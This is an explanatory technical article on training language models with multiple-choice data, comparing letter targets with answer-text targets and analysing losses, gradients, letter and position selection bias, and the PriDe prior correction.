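# Training language models on answer letters or on answer text in multiple-choice preference learning

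## What does it mean to train on the letter or on the answer text?

Multiple-choice preference learning further trains a language model on questions that come with a list of possible answers, one of which is correct. A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible continuation is. It gets most of its abilities from training on a very large body of text, and developers then adjust it on smaller, more deliberately chosen sets of examples. Exam questions suit this second stage because their correct answers are already recorded.

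One question from school biology will serve as the example throughout:

> Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
> (A) oxygen (B) carbon dioxide (C) nitrogen (D) hydrogen

The correct answer in this example can be given as the option letter, (B), or as the answer text, "carbon dioxide". The letter stands for carbon dioxide only in this list. The three wrong options are called distractors. A developer can train the model to produce either the letter or the text. An examiner would give the same mark for both, but they differ a good deal as training material.

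### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose that after the gas question the model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.5, and then gives "dioxide" a probability of 0.9 after "carbon". The whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

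Products of many small numbers are unwieldy, so researchers add the logarithms instead. In this invented case, the log-probability of "carbon dioxide" is −0.69 plus −0.11, or −0.80. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the first big stage of training increases this same sum, taken over all the tokens of the training text.

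In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies hand-picked examples, each with a prompt and a target output, and training makes the target's tokens more probable after that prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a per-token update. The training data includes no wrong answers. If the target is "carbon dioxide", "oxygen" loses probability only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one.

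A letter is normally a single token, so a model trained on the letter learns from only one prediction per question. Many vocabularies, however, have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space in front of it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares test results when the tester reads one token or the other. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) cite swings in accuracy of up to 11% from this choice alone, enough to change which model ranks first.

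### How an exam question becomes a preference

Preference learning adds the comparison between outputs that supervised fine-tuning lacks. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) describes the data in their simplest form as a prompt, an output and a label that records how good the output is. The label usually comes from a person or another model picking the better of two outputs for the same prompt, which gives a preference pair of one preferred and one rejected output.

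The best-known way to use such pairs starts with training a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will like. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers and the reward model's scores determine which ones to encourage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, by making the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. *DiARC* (2026) uses DPO for abstract reasoning puzzles, pairing correct solutions with plausible wrong ones.

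Someone still has to produce the pairs, which is expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract for human preference data is about $500,000. Models can replace the people, but this requires a more complicated setup. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt, having a large judge model score them (usually from 1 to 10 for helpfulness), and pairing the best with the worst.

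A multiple-choice item already comes with one preferred answer and several rejected ones, so the gas question yields three pairs: carbon dioxide over oxygen, over nitrogen and over hydrogen. SciQ, a science benchmark that Sood and Savelka use, has 11,679 four-option training questions, which would make about 35,000 pairs without anyone having to compare answers. Both surveys allow for preferences that come from simple rules instead of human raters. Lambert gives the example of mathematics, where a correct answer can be the preferred output and an incorrect one the rejected output.

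"Preference" is a slightly odd word for multiple-choice pairs. Lambert points out that in ordinary preference data, the preferred answer is often just the better of two, and both may be wrong. In multiple-choice pairs, the preferred answer is correct and the rejected ones are wrong, assuming the answer key is sound. These pairs can therefore train a model on something narrower than taste or tone, but much easier to check.

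This convenience also has a drawback, since an exam author wrote the options for students and Lambert reports that preference training works best on outputs the model itself has recently produced. If the model would never have answered "hydrogen", a pair that trains it against that answer has little to correct. This may be less of a problem with letters, since a model that sees the list and is asked for a letter will produce one of the same four anyway.

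### One item, three targets

The developer now has to decide which form of the answer goes into the training data. The gas question can take these forms:

| Kind of training | Target in supervised fine-tuning | Preferred output in a pair | Rejected output in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter training | (B) | (B) | (A) |
| Text training | carbon dioxide | carbon dioxide | oxygen |
| Letter-plus-text training | (B) carbon dioxide | (B) carbon dioxide | (A) oxygen |

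The table leaves out the prompt, which matters nearly as much. Letter training has to show the options, since (B) means nothing without them, but text training can show or hide them. A model can copy "carbon dioxide" from the list if the options are shown, but has to produce the words from what it has stored if they are hidden. In letter-plus-text training, the letter comes first, so after "(B)" the model mostly has to copy the text of option B.

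Sood and Savelka lay out a single item in the same way. It comes from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model must find the sensible ending to a short scene, here a man on a roof who "starts pulling up roofing". In the letter version, the prompt lists four endings and asks for one letter only, and the training target is D. In the text version, the prompt gives only the scene, and training raises the probability of the words of the true ending. They also try a version in which a small added layer gives each of the four completed scenes a score, and training pushes the true one's score above the rest. The model doesn't produce an answer in this version, but it still counts as text training because the layer scores the words of the answers. For the gas question, this would mean scoring the question four times, each time with a different gas after it.

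Hiding the list of options works for the gas question, but not for a question that depends on the list, such as "Which of these quotations comes from *Macbeth*?" In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice items in other formats, but only after at least three of four language models had voted that the item could stand on its own. A developer who wants to train on answer text without showing the options may therefore have to discard part of an exam collection.

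Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProDS*, built preference pairs from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 multiple-choice subjects whose answer key gives only letters. To give the pairs more meaning, they replaced the letters with the full text of the options, using the correct option as the preferred output and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one. Their method scored 50.8 on MMLU, compared with 50.2 for an earlier method. They attribute the small size of this gain to MMLU's letter format and describe the preference information in such responses as "relatively scarce".

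The experiment by Guo and colleagues gives this plausible guess little support. They used the pairs to select training data for another model. Testing the guess would require training one model on letters and another on text, which they did not do. Their gain on TyDiQA, a benchmark whose answers are phrases from a passage, was even smaller, at 0.4 points.

### Why letters are popular

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued for letters when most testers still hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Part of the argument is that letters take less computation. With four options, scoring the texts takes four runs of the model, or eight with one common correction for wording, while scoring a letter takes one. This difference applies to testing and to training that scores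 every option, but supervised fine-tuning on the right answer's text needs only that one text. The model can also compare the options when it sees them together. A letter also has no style, whereas the probability of "carbon dioxide" depends partly on whether it is the answer and partly on how common the phrase is in English, and nobody has found a way to separate the two completely.

Training on letters also avoids problems with answer length. Each additional token adds a negative number to an answer's log-probability, so longer answers tend to score lower unless the score is corrected for length. A model trained on preference pairs may also learn that longer (or shorter) answers are better and miss the intended lesson. The LLM-jp-4 developers dealt with this by discarding every pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. They designed the rule for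 full chat responses, but it can also be applied to the gas question. If "carbon dioxide" is two tokens and "oxygen" is one, the ratio is 2 and the pair is discarded. The pair "B" over "A" is kept, as letter pairs nearly always will be.

Letters are also easier to grade than free text. A short rule can check whether a model answered B, but "CO2", "carbon dioxide gas" and "the carbon dioxide in the air" can all be correct, and a strict comparison with the key would mark them all wrong. Liu and colleagues graded most lettered answers by rule, using judge models only when an output contained no clear letter or several. For fill-in-the-blank and open answers, they always used a majority vote of three judge models. Their automatic grades agreed with human grades about 95% of the time on a sample of 200 responses, but matching a letter to a key makes fewer errors than that. Exact grading matters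 most when a developer rewards answers the model has produced itself, because grading errors then become training errors.

Letters are still used because of these advantages. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026) describes a model that gets a case, the rules that apply and a list of possible decisions, each labelled with a letter. The developers read the model's scores for those letters after one run and fine-tune it to make the right letter more probable. The model writes neither answer text nor reasoning. Training on answer text would probably add little here, since the product will always have a list of decisions to choose from.

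### Why letters are suspect

If carbon dioxide and hydrogen swap places in the list, the right letter changes from B to D, though the fact about plants stays the same. The letter by itself carries no information about gases. A target of "(B)" gives the same training signal whether the model knew the fact and found the matching option, ruled out the other three, or has a habit of answering B, a form of what researchers call selection bias. The WenSight developers shuffle the options during training, which makes a fixed habit useless on average but does not distinguish knowledge from elimination.

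To answer by letter, a model that has learned the relevant fact must also link each letter to the text beside it, a skill Robinson and colleagues named symbol binding. In their example, GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans in that order and put the highest probability on A, for pizza. When they reversed the order, the highest probability stayed on A, which now meant French beans. Two later models built from GPT-3 handled reordering far better, so the failure is not inherent in letters, but it shows that a letter can be a poor guide to which answer a model treats as correct.

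Letter training may still teach facts. Picking carbon dioxide out of a shuffled list is easier for a model that has some connection between photosynthesis and carbon dioxide, so training on letters might well strengthen that connection. But it might equally strengthen only the binding of letters to options, or the elimination of unlikely options, and the score on lettered questions would still rise. Liu and colleagues point out that multiple-choice accuracy combines having the knowledge with being able to use it in that format, and that people using these systems rarely ask multiple-choice questions. Somebody who wants to know about photosynthesis types the question without listing possible answers. Training on "(B)" or on "carbon dioxide" may help the model answer that question, or it may only make the model better at choosing from a list.

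## What does each training objective reward?

Each training step adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its outputs) to slightly reduce the loss, a number computed for every training example. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

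### The loss on a letter

In letter training, the prompt x contains the question and all four options, and the target for the gas question is B:

> letter loss = −log p(B | x)

Here p(B | x) is the probability that the next token after the prompt is "B". Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.35, C 0.15 and D 0.10, ignoring the small probability of all other tokens. The loss is −log 0.35, or 1.05 nats. Guessing would give each letter 0.25 and a loss of 1.39, so the model does somewhat better than guessing on this question, even though its top answer is oxygen.

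The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of these exponentials. The gradient on a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit increases, so training pushes down logits with positive gradients and pushes up those with negative gradients. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for cross-entropy is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. For the gas question, the gradients are +0.40 for A, −0.65 for B, +0.15 for C and +0.10 for D.

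B's logit therefore goes up and the other letters' logits go down, with A's falling the most because A had the highest probability. If one step changed the logits by exactly these amounts, B's probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.58 and A's would drop from 0.40 to 0.23. Real steps are much smaller, and they change the logits indirectly, by changing the weights.

This calculation doesn't use the words "carbon dioxide", so the gradients would be the same whether the model had the wrong gas, matched the right gas to the wrong letter, or tended to answer A. Wang and colleagues raise a similar problem with cross-entropy in general. The push is largest when the model assigns the target a low probability, which can mean either that the model has something to learn or that the data are wrong. If the answer key listed D by mistake, D's logit would get a push of 0.90, more than the 0.65 that the correct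 letter gets.

### The loss on the answer text

Text training can hide the options. Write q for the question alone and w₁, w₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer:

> text loss = −[log p(w₁ | q) + log p(w₂ | q, w₁) + …]

This loss is the answer's negative log-probability, summed over its tokens. With probabilities of 0.50 for "carbon" and 0.90 for "dioxide", as before, the loss for "carbon dioxide" is 0.80 nats. Its gradient is −0.50 on the logit of "carbon" and −0.10 on the logit of "dioxide". Sood and Savelka leave the question's tokens out of the sum so that the model is trained to predict only the answer.

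The letter B competes mainly with three other letters, while "carbon" competes with the whole vocabulary, so the lower text loss (0.80, versus 1.05 for the letter) doesn't mean that the model is better at the text version. Suppose that after the bare question the model also gives 0.20 to "oxygen", 0.10 to "CO" (the start of "CO2") and 0.08 to "Plants" (the start of a full sentence). By the same rule, training pushes each of these down in proportion to its probability. Lowering "oxygen" is useful, but "CO" and "Plants" could both have led to a correct answer.

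Text training with a single target wording thus rewards the wording along with the fact. It also makes little use of the exam author's distractors. If "nitrogen" has a probability of 0.05 and "hydrogen" 0.02, they get pushes of 0.05 and 0.02, the same as any other words with those probabilities.

### The letter followed by the text

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, trained models on the letter alone and on the letter followed by the answer text, with the options visible both times. They hoped that the extra words would help the model connect each letter to what it stands for. Their loss is an average over the target's tokens. If y₁ to y_T are those tokens and T is their number, then:

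> letter-plus-text loss = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

The target for the gas question becomes "B: carbon dioxide", which is four tokens if "carbon" and "dioxide" are one token each. The model then learns from four predictions instead of the one it had in letter training.

Three of these predictions may teach the model very little. In standard fine-tuning, the model predicts each token after reading the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) relies on it to extend an analysis of single predictions to whole answers. In the gas question, a model that would have answered A reads "B:" before it predicts "carbon", so it only has to copy the text of option B.

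Here are the figures for the whole target, with invented but plausible probabilities for the last three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats | Gradient on its logit | The same after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.35 | 1.05 | −0.65 | −0.163 |
| : | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.003 |
| carbon | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| dioxide | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.003 |

The letter accounts for 1.05 of the 1.09 nats of loss, or about 96%. Averaging divides everything by four, which brings the loss to 0.27. The result is close to letter training with a smaller step.

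How much the smaller step matters depends on the rest of the set-up. Adam, the most common method for turning gradients into parameter updates, largely cancels a factor that is the same for every example, but this factor varies with the length of the answer. The letter keeps a third of its weight if the answer text is one token long, but only a twenty-second if it is twenty tokens long. Questions with short answers would then have more influence on how the model learns to choose letters, for no good reason.

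Some evidence supports this argument's assumption that copying is easy. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and found that every model wrote the right colour every time, even those that did badly when they had to answer the same questions with a letter.

However, copying a colour out of a sentence is easier than copying the option that stands beside "B". The second task needs symbol binding in reverse, from letter to text. A model without that skill would spread its guesses for "carbon" over all four gases. The loss on the text would then be substantial, and training on it could teach the model which text belongs to which letter. The copying argument is therefore weakest for the models that Xue and colleagues wanted to repair. They found no clear pattern of lower letter bias after adding the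 text, and then tried losses that gave the letter extra weight or included wrong pairings of letter and text.

When the target puts the text first, as in "carbon dioxide (B)", the model has to choose among the gases at the word "carbon", before it reaches the letter. If it is as unsure as before, most of the 1.05 nats will now fall on that word, and the model can then look up the matching letter in the list of options. A habit of answering A no longer helps it choose the gas, though a habit of choosing the first option still would.

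More generally, the loss is concentrated on the first token that distinguishes the options. If one distractor were "carbon monoxide", some of the loss would move from "carbon" to "dioxide". When the answer text comes first, the model can still pick from a visible list, which is easier than recalling the answer with the options hidden.

These are all predictions from the formulas, and only training runs can confirm them. If they are right, letter-plus-text training should give results close to those of letter training in any model that already binds letters to answers well, and putting the text before the letter should change the results more than adding the text did.

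### One score for each candidate

Another loss brings the distractors in as texts. It applies softmax to one score s for each pairing of the question with an option:

> candidate loss = −log [exp(s_correct) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄))]

Sood and Savelka compute the score with their added layer, which replaces the one that normally produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. After the model processes the question and one option, the layer multiplies each of the model's internal values at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. This takes only 1,024 new weights in the smallest model they used.

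The score can also come from the model's token probabilities. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and adds a loss that lowers the probability of wrong answers. Robinson and colleagues describe this length correction as taking the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens.

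For the gas question, "carbon dioxide" has an average log-probability of −0.80 / 2 = −0.40. With the probabilities given earlier, "oxygen" scores −1.61, "nitrogen" −3.00 and "hydrogen" −3.91. Softmax turns these four scores into shares of 0.71, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.02, and the loss is 0.34 nats. The gradient on each score is its share minus its target (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others), which gives −0.29 for carbon dioxide and +0.21 for oxygen.

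This loss depends only on the differences between the scores, so it can fall even when the right answer becomes less probable. Suppose that training made "carbon dioxide" ten times less probable, at 0.045, and each distractor a hundred times less probable. The loss would fall from 0.34 to about 0.01, even though the model would be much less likely to give the right answer to someone who simply asked the question. The ordinary text loss would rise. The formula with the added layer doesn't include the probability of writing the words at all.

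The letter loss has nearly the same form. As long as the four letters take up almost all the probability, it too is a softmax over four scores, one for each option. But in letter training the model produces all four scores after reading the whole list, while in candidate scoring it reads each option on its own.

### Three choices that often change together

Each loss reflects three separate decisions: whether the prompt includes the options, whether the target is the letter, the text or both, and whether the loss uses the wrong options.

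| Objective | Options visible? | Target | Part played by wrong options in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter loss | Yes | Letter | Their letters are the rivals |
| Text loss, options hidden | No | Text | Hardly any |
| Text loss, options visible | Yes | Text | Their first words are the main rivals |
| Letter-plus-text loss | Yes | Letter, then text | Their letters are the rivals |
| Candidate loss | No, one at a time | Text | Each wrong text has its own score |

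The two versions of the text loss have the same formula, but they train the model differently because only one includes the list of options in the prompt. With the list in the prompt, a model that is likely to copy from it will put most of its probability on the first words of the options. The probability of a wrong option such as "nitrogen" might then rise from 0.05 to 0.15, and the loss would push it down correspondingly harder. The distractors therefore affect training even though they don't appear in the formula. Preference losses such as DPO include the rejected answer in the formula itself.

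Experiments that compare training on letters with training on text rarely change only one of three things: the target, whether the model sees the list of options, and whether competing answers are present. Xue and colleagues come close, since both of their models saw the options and only the target differed. Sood and Savelka change all three when they compare letter training with training on the correct text alone. If the letter-trained model does better in their comparison, the reason could be any of the three.

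The candidate loss is a better comparison for the text loss. Both use text as the target and never show the model the options together, so they differ mainly in whether the loss includes wrong answers. They also differ in the added layer, which only the candidate loss uses. A direct test of letters against text would show the options in both conditions and change only the target.

### How training on a letter can change knowledge

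Letter training can still change what the model has stored about gases, because a training step changes the weights that produced the letter, and the model may also use some of those weights to answer the question without options.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) for how one training step on a prompt x changes the model's predictions on another prompt x′. Leaving out a small remainder, it is:

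> change in log p(y | x′) = −η × A × K × G

G lists the gradients on the logits for the training example. For the gas question, these include the +0.40, −0.65, +0.15 and +0.10 from earlier. η is the step size. K measures how much the logits on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and A converts the resulting changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

Let x be the lettered gas question and x′ the same question without options. If the weight changes that raise the probability of "B" after x have no effect on "carbon" after x′, the relevant entry of K is zero. If they do have an effect, training on the letter also raises or lowers the probability of the words. K has to be measured for each model, so the formula alone doesn't determine which case holds, but it does show that training can change outputs other than its target.

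Wiegreffe and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when it answers by letter. They used questions that the model answered correctly with the right option under either of two letters. They then copied the model's internal state at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the state at layer 24 was decisive. The important part was attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Later layers, mainly 26 and 29, then raised the logit of the chosen letter.

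The same layers did this for questions about school subjects, everyday scenes and colours, which suggests a general routine for choosing letters. When a model is trained on the letter B, the gradient passes back through the late layers that make B more likely, the attention that selects an option, and the earlier computation that favoured one option over the others. Training could improve any of these. Changes to the earlier computation are the most likely to help when the question is asked without options, because a connection between photosynthesis and carbon dioxide is useful there too.

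Shuffling the options removes the benefit of favoring a particular letter, which should shift training towards that connection. But better symbol binding, the ability to match each letter to its option's text, remains just as useful.

Which of these improves may depend on what the model lacks. Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test in which the prompt states the answer, as in the corn example, and the model only has to give the letter of the right colour. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on this test but did much worse on MMLU and on HellaSwag, the scene-completion benchmark. Such a model already binds letters to answers well, so further letter training on exam questions can gain little from better binding. Most of any improvement has to come from the content of the questions or from shortcuts.

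An earlier version of the same model might not yet have learned the answer format. When Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the base version of Olmo 7B at several points in its initial training, its score on the colour test rose from near chance to nearly perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 steps. Letter training before that rise would probably have taught the model the answer format first. This is a reason to expect letter training to affect weak and strong models differently, even with the same questions and loss.

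### Other ways to lower the same loss

Elimination is the most obvious shortcut. A model that can rule out nitrogen and hydrogen, but can't choose between the other two gases, has a letter loss of 0.69 nats, half the 1.39 nats of blind guessing. It may rule them out only because "photosynthesis" often appears near both "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide" in ordinary text. That association is a kind of knowledge, but it isn't enough to answer the question.

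An option's style or length can also reveal whether it is correct. Benchmark builders try to remove such clues, as Sood and Savelka's descriptions of their test sets show. HellaSwag's wrong endings were filtered so that they remain fluent and fit the grammar of the scene. WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark with two choices, was similarly filtered to remove word associations and accidental clues from the question writers. The harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, includes only items that both a simple text search and a method based on word co-occurrence answered incorrectly. Clues like these would lower both the candidate loss and the letter loss, because a clue in an option's wording is still present when the model reads the options one at a time.

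Hiding the options prevents the model from answering by elimination but allows other shortcuts. In the running example, 0.08 of the probability went to "Plants", as the start of a full sentence. A model that learns to answer in bare noun phrases will take most of that probability away from "Plants" and give some of it to "carbon", so its text loss falls on every question in the set without it learning any facts. It can also learn which answers are common. If half of a biology collection's answers were "carbon dioxide", the model could lower its average loss by giving that phrase a higher probability after every question.

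Only training on letters offers the shortcut of learning how often each letter is correct. Averaged over a whole training set, the gradient on A's logit is the average probability the model gives to A, minus the share of questions whose answer is A. If the model gives A 0.40 on average and A is right 22% of the time, the average gradient is 0.18, and training lowers A's logit. The letter loss therefore moves the model's average probability for each letter towards that letter's share of the answer key. This corrects an existing preference for particular letters if the key is balanced, but an unbalanced key can create such a preference.

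In the MMLU training set that Xue and colleagues used, A was the correct letter for 22.2% of the questions, B for 25.8%, C for 26.9% and D for 25.1%. In CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions with five options, each letter had close to 20%. The models' selection bias was smaller on CommonsenseQA, and Xue and colleagues suspect that the training data are the reason. But the uneven shares in MMLU reward a letter preference only very slightly. A model that ignored the questions and learned only these shares would have a loss of 1.384 nats, compared with 1.386 for one that gave all four letters equal probability. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and the more often a model is unsure, the more often a letter preference can affect its answer. When the model can't tell the options apart at all, even a slight preference decides the answer.

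## Do language models favour certain letters and positions?

Language models can favour certain letters before any letter training. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, drew 1,000 questions from MMLU so that each of the four letters was correct 250 times. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, favoured C, choosing it for 32.3%. The experimenters did not fine-tune either model, so these preferences were already present in the models as released.

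Such selection bias can have two sources. With token bias, the model gives a letter such as "A" extra probability as the next token, whatever option it labels. With position bias, the model favours an option because of its place in the list, such as first, whatever its letter. In the gas question, carbon dioxide is both option B and the second option, and B is second in nearly all other exam questions too. Ordinary questions therefore can't show whether a model that answers B too often favours the letter or the position.

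Listing the options with their letters out of order can help distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. If the options read (B) oxygen, (D) carbon dioxide, (A) nitrogen, (C) hydrogen, a model that could not answer the question would choose nitrogen if it favoured the letter A, but oxygen if it favoured the first position.

### Moving every correct answer to one letter

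The answer-moving test measures the two biases together. The tester rearranges the options so that the correct answer is always A, runs the whole exam, and then does the same for B, C and D. A model that went only by content would score the same all four times. Zheng and colleagues ran the test on MMLU, without example questions in the prompt, and got these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D | Best minus worst |
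|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

Llama-30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the answers in their original order, but 3 points above it when every correct answer was placed under A. A high score in one column isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model that always answered A would score 100% in the "All A" column and 0% in the others.

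Zheng and colleagues also wanted a measure of letter bias that works on an exam in its original order. They calculated a recall for each letter. The recall for A is the share of questions with A as the correct answer that the model gets right. RStd is the standard deviation of these recalls. They didn't simply count how often the model picks each letter, because the answer key may be uneven. If A is correct for 40% of the questions, a model that gets everything right will choose A 40% of the time.

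If a model's recalls for A, B, C and D are 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, their mean is 65% and the deviations from it are 15, 5, −5 and −15 points. The RStd is the square root of the average squared deviation, which here is 11.2 points. A model that answers every question correctly has a recall of 100% for each letter, so its RStd is zero even if some letters are the correct answer more often than others. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an RStd of 5.5 on MMLU.

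Across 20 models and three benchmarks, selection bias was common, but models differed in which letters they favoured. Llama models of different sizes had different preferences despite being trained on the same data, which suggests that some letter being correct too often in the training text is not the only cause. Each model's preference was fairly similar across subjects, but adding example questions to the prompt could change it. Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured C with five.

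### Is it the letter or the place?

Zheng and colleagues changed the labels in two ways to separate letter preference from position preference. In one version they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every position, and a preference for one position spreads evenly over the letters. If position were the main cause, RStd calculated by letter should fall towards zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it fell only from 5.5 to 5.1.

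In the other version, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose. The options were still listed one after another, so position bias could still affect the choice, but RStd fell to 1.0. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 67.2% to 66.7%. They concluded that token bias is one main cause of selection bias, and that position bias exists but is irregular.

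This is good evidence about GPT-3.5 Turbo, but weaker evidence about language models in general. Removing the letters also changes how the model answers, and for the open models the researchers compared length-corrected probabilities of the option texts instead of reading off a letter. Part of the drop in RStd could come from that change. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B also still had a pronounced bias without the letters. In Llama-2-70B, the bias grew slightly on MMLU and on ARC, the school science benchmark, possibly because the letter and position biases had partly offset each other.

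In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the shuffling on 11 models. RStd rose from 8.5 to 23.7 in Llama-2-7B and fell from 11.0 to 1.9 in Llama-2-70B-chat, and the other nine models fell between these two. They called the test inconclusive. That seems right for models in general, but the drop in Llama-2-70B-chat is what one would expect if position had mattered a great deal in that model. All 11 models also lost accuracy, so shuffling the letters makes the questions harder as well as breaking the link between letter and position.

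They replaced A, B, C and D with œ, §, a Cyrillic letter and ü, which are rare symbols with no natural order. If the bias came only from the models' exposure to the letters, it should have disappeared. Instead, on the full MMLU set, RStd rose in ten of the 11 models and stayed at 3.2 in Llama-2-70B. The most extreme case was Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. Its RStd rose from 4.0 to 39.1 and its accuracy fell from 54.5% to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

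The Phi-2 result suggests a problem with the method. A model that can't link § to the text beside it has to guess, and may choose the same symbol nearly every time. The swap would then create a new token bias, and measuring that bias would reveal little about the original one.

Alzahrani and colleagues then shuffled the options while still using the rare symbols, on three MMLU subjects edited so that no option referred to another (as in "both A and B"). They either moved the texts and kept the symbols in a fixed order, or moved the symbols and kept the texts in place. Moving the symbols cut RStd from 29.5 to 15.8 in Llama-2-70B-chat, raised it from 25.8 to 28.6 in Llama-2-7B, and left it at 22.8 in Yi-6B. A large fall suggests that the model's preferences for certain symbols and certain positions had reinforced each other while the symbols stayed in a fixed order.

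The smaller changes may be noise. With about 100 questions in a subject, each symbol marks the correct answer roughly 25 times, and at these accuracies an unbiased model would have an RStd of 7 or 8 points by chance.

The experiment shows that selection bias doesn't depend on the letters A to D, since it persists with labels that the models have hardly ever seen on an exam. But Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how much of the bias comes from the label and how much from the position. A cleaner design would put every label in every position equally often, over thousands of questions, and calculate recall for each label and each position.

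### Dividing out the letter prior

A tester who only wants fairer answers can leave that question unsettled. Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, which treats the model's probability for a letter as a product of two parts:

> observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the text under it

The prior is the probability the letter would get if the content favoured no option. The sign ∝ means that the four products still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

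To estimate the prior for the gas question, the tester asks it four times, rotating the gases so that each appears once beside each letter. The tester then averages each letter's log-probability over the four versions. Each gas contributes once to each letter's average, so their effect is the same in all four averages, and any differences between the averages come from the letters. Applying softmax to the averages gives the prior.

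The tester does this for a small share of the questions, say 5%, averages the priors, and uses that average for the rest. This takes 1.15 runs per question, compared with four for rotating every question, and it doesn't need the answer key.

The correction divides the model's probability for each letter by the estimated prior for that letter. In the earlier example, the model gave A 0.40, B 0.35, C 0.15 and D 0.10, so it answered oxygen. Suppose the estimated prior is 0.35 for A, 0.27 for B, 0.22 for C and 0.16 for D. Dividing gives 1.14, 1.30, 0.68 and 0.63, which rescale to 0.31, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.17, so the model's answer changes to carbon dioxide by a small margin.

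PriDe assumes that the order of the options changes neither the prior nor the model's beliefs about the texts. That can't be exactly true, but over the 20 models the correction turned more wrong answers into right ones than right answers into wrong ones. The estimated prior combines token bias and position bias, because the letter B stays second while the option texts rotate. PriDe's success is therefore not evidence that the letters, rather than their positions, cause the bias.

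### Why a small prior matters most when the model is unsure

PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually already among the model's top two. This follows from the formula, because a prior can reverse the order of two options only if it favours one letter by a larger factor than the model's beliefs favour the other option's text.

Take a prior that gives A one and a half times the weight of each other letter. These are the results for the gas question, with carbon dioxide under B and oxygen under A, for four invented levels of knowledge:

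| Belief in carbon dioxide | Belief in oxygen | Probability of B | Probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 | B |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.27 | B |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.41 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 | A |

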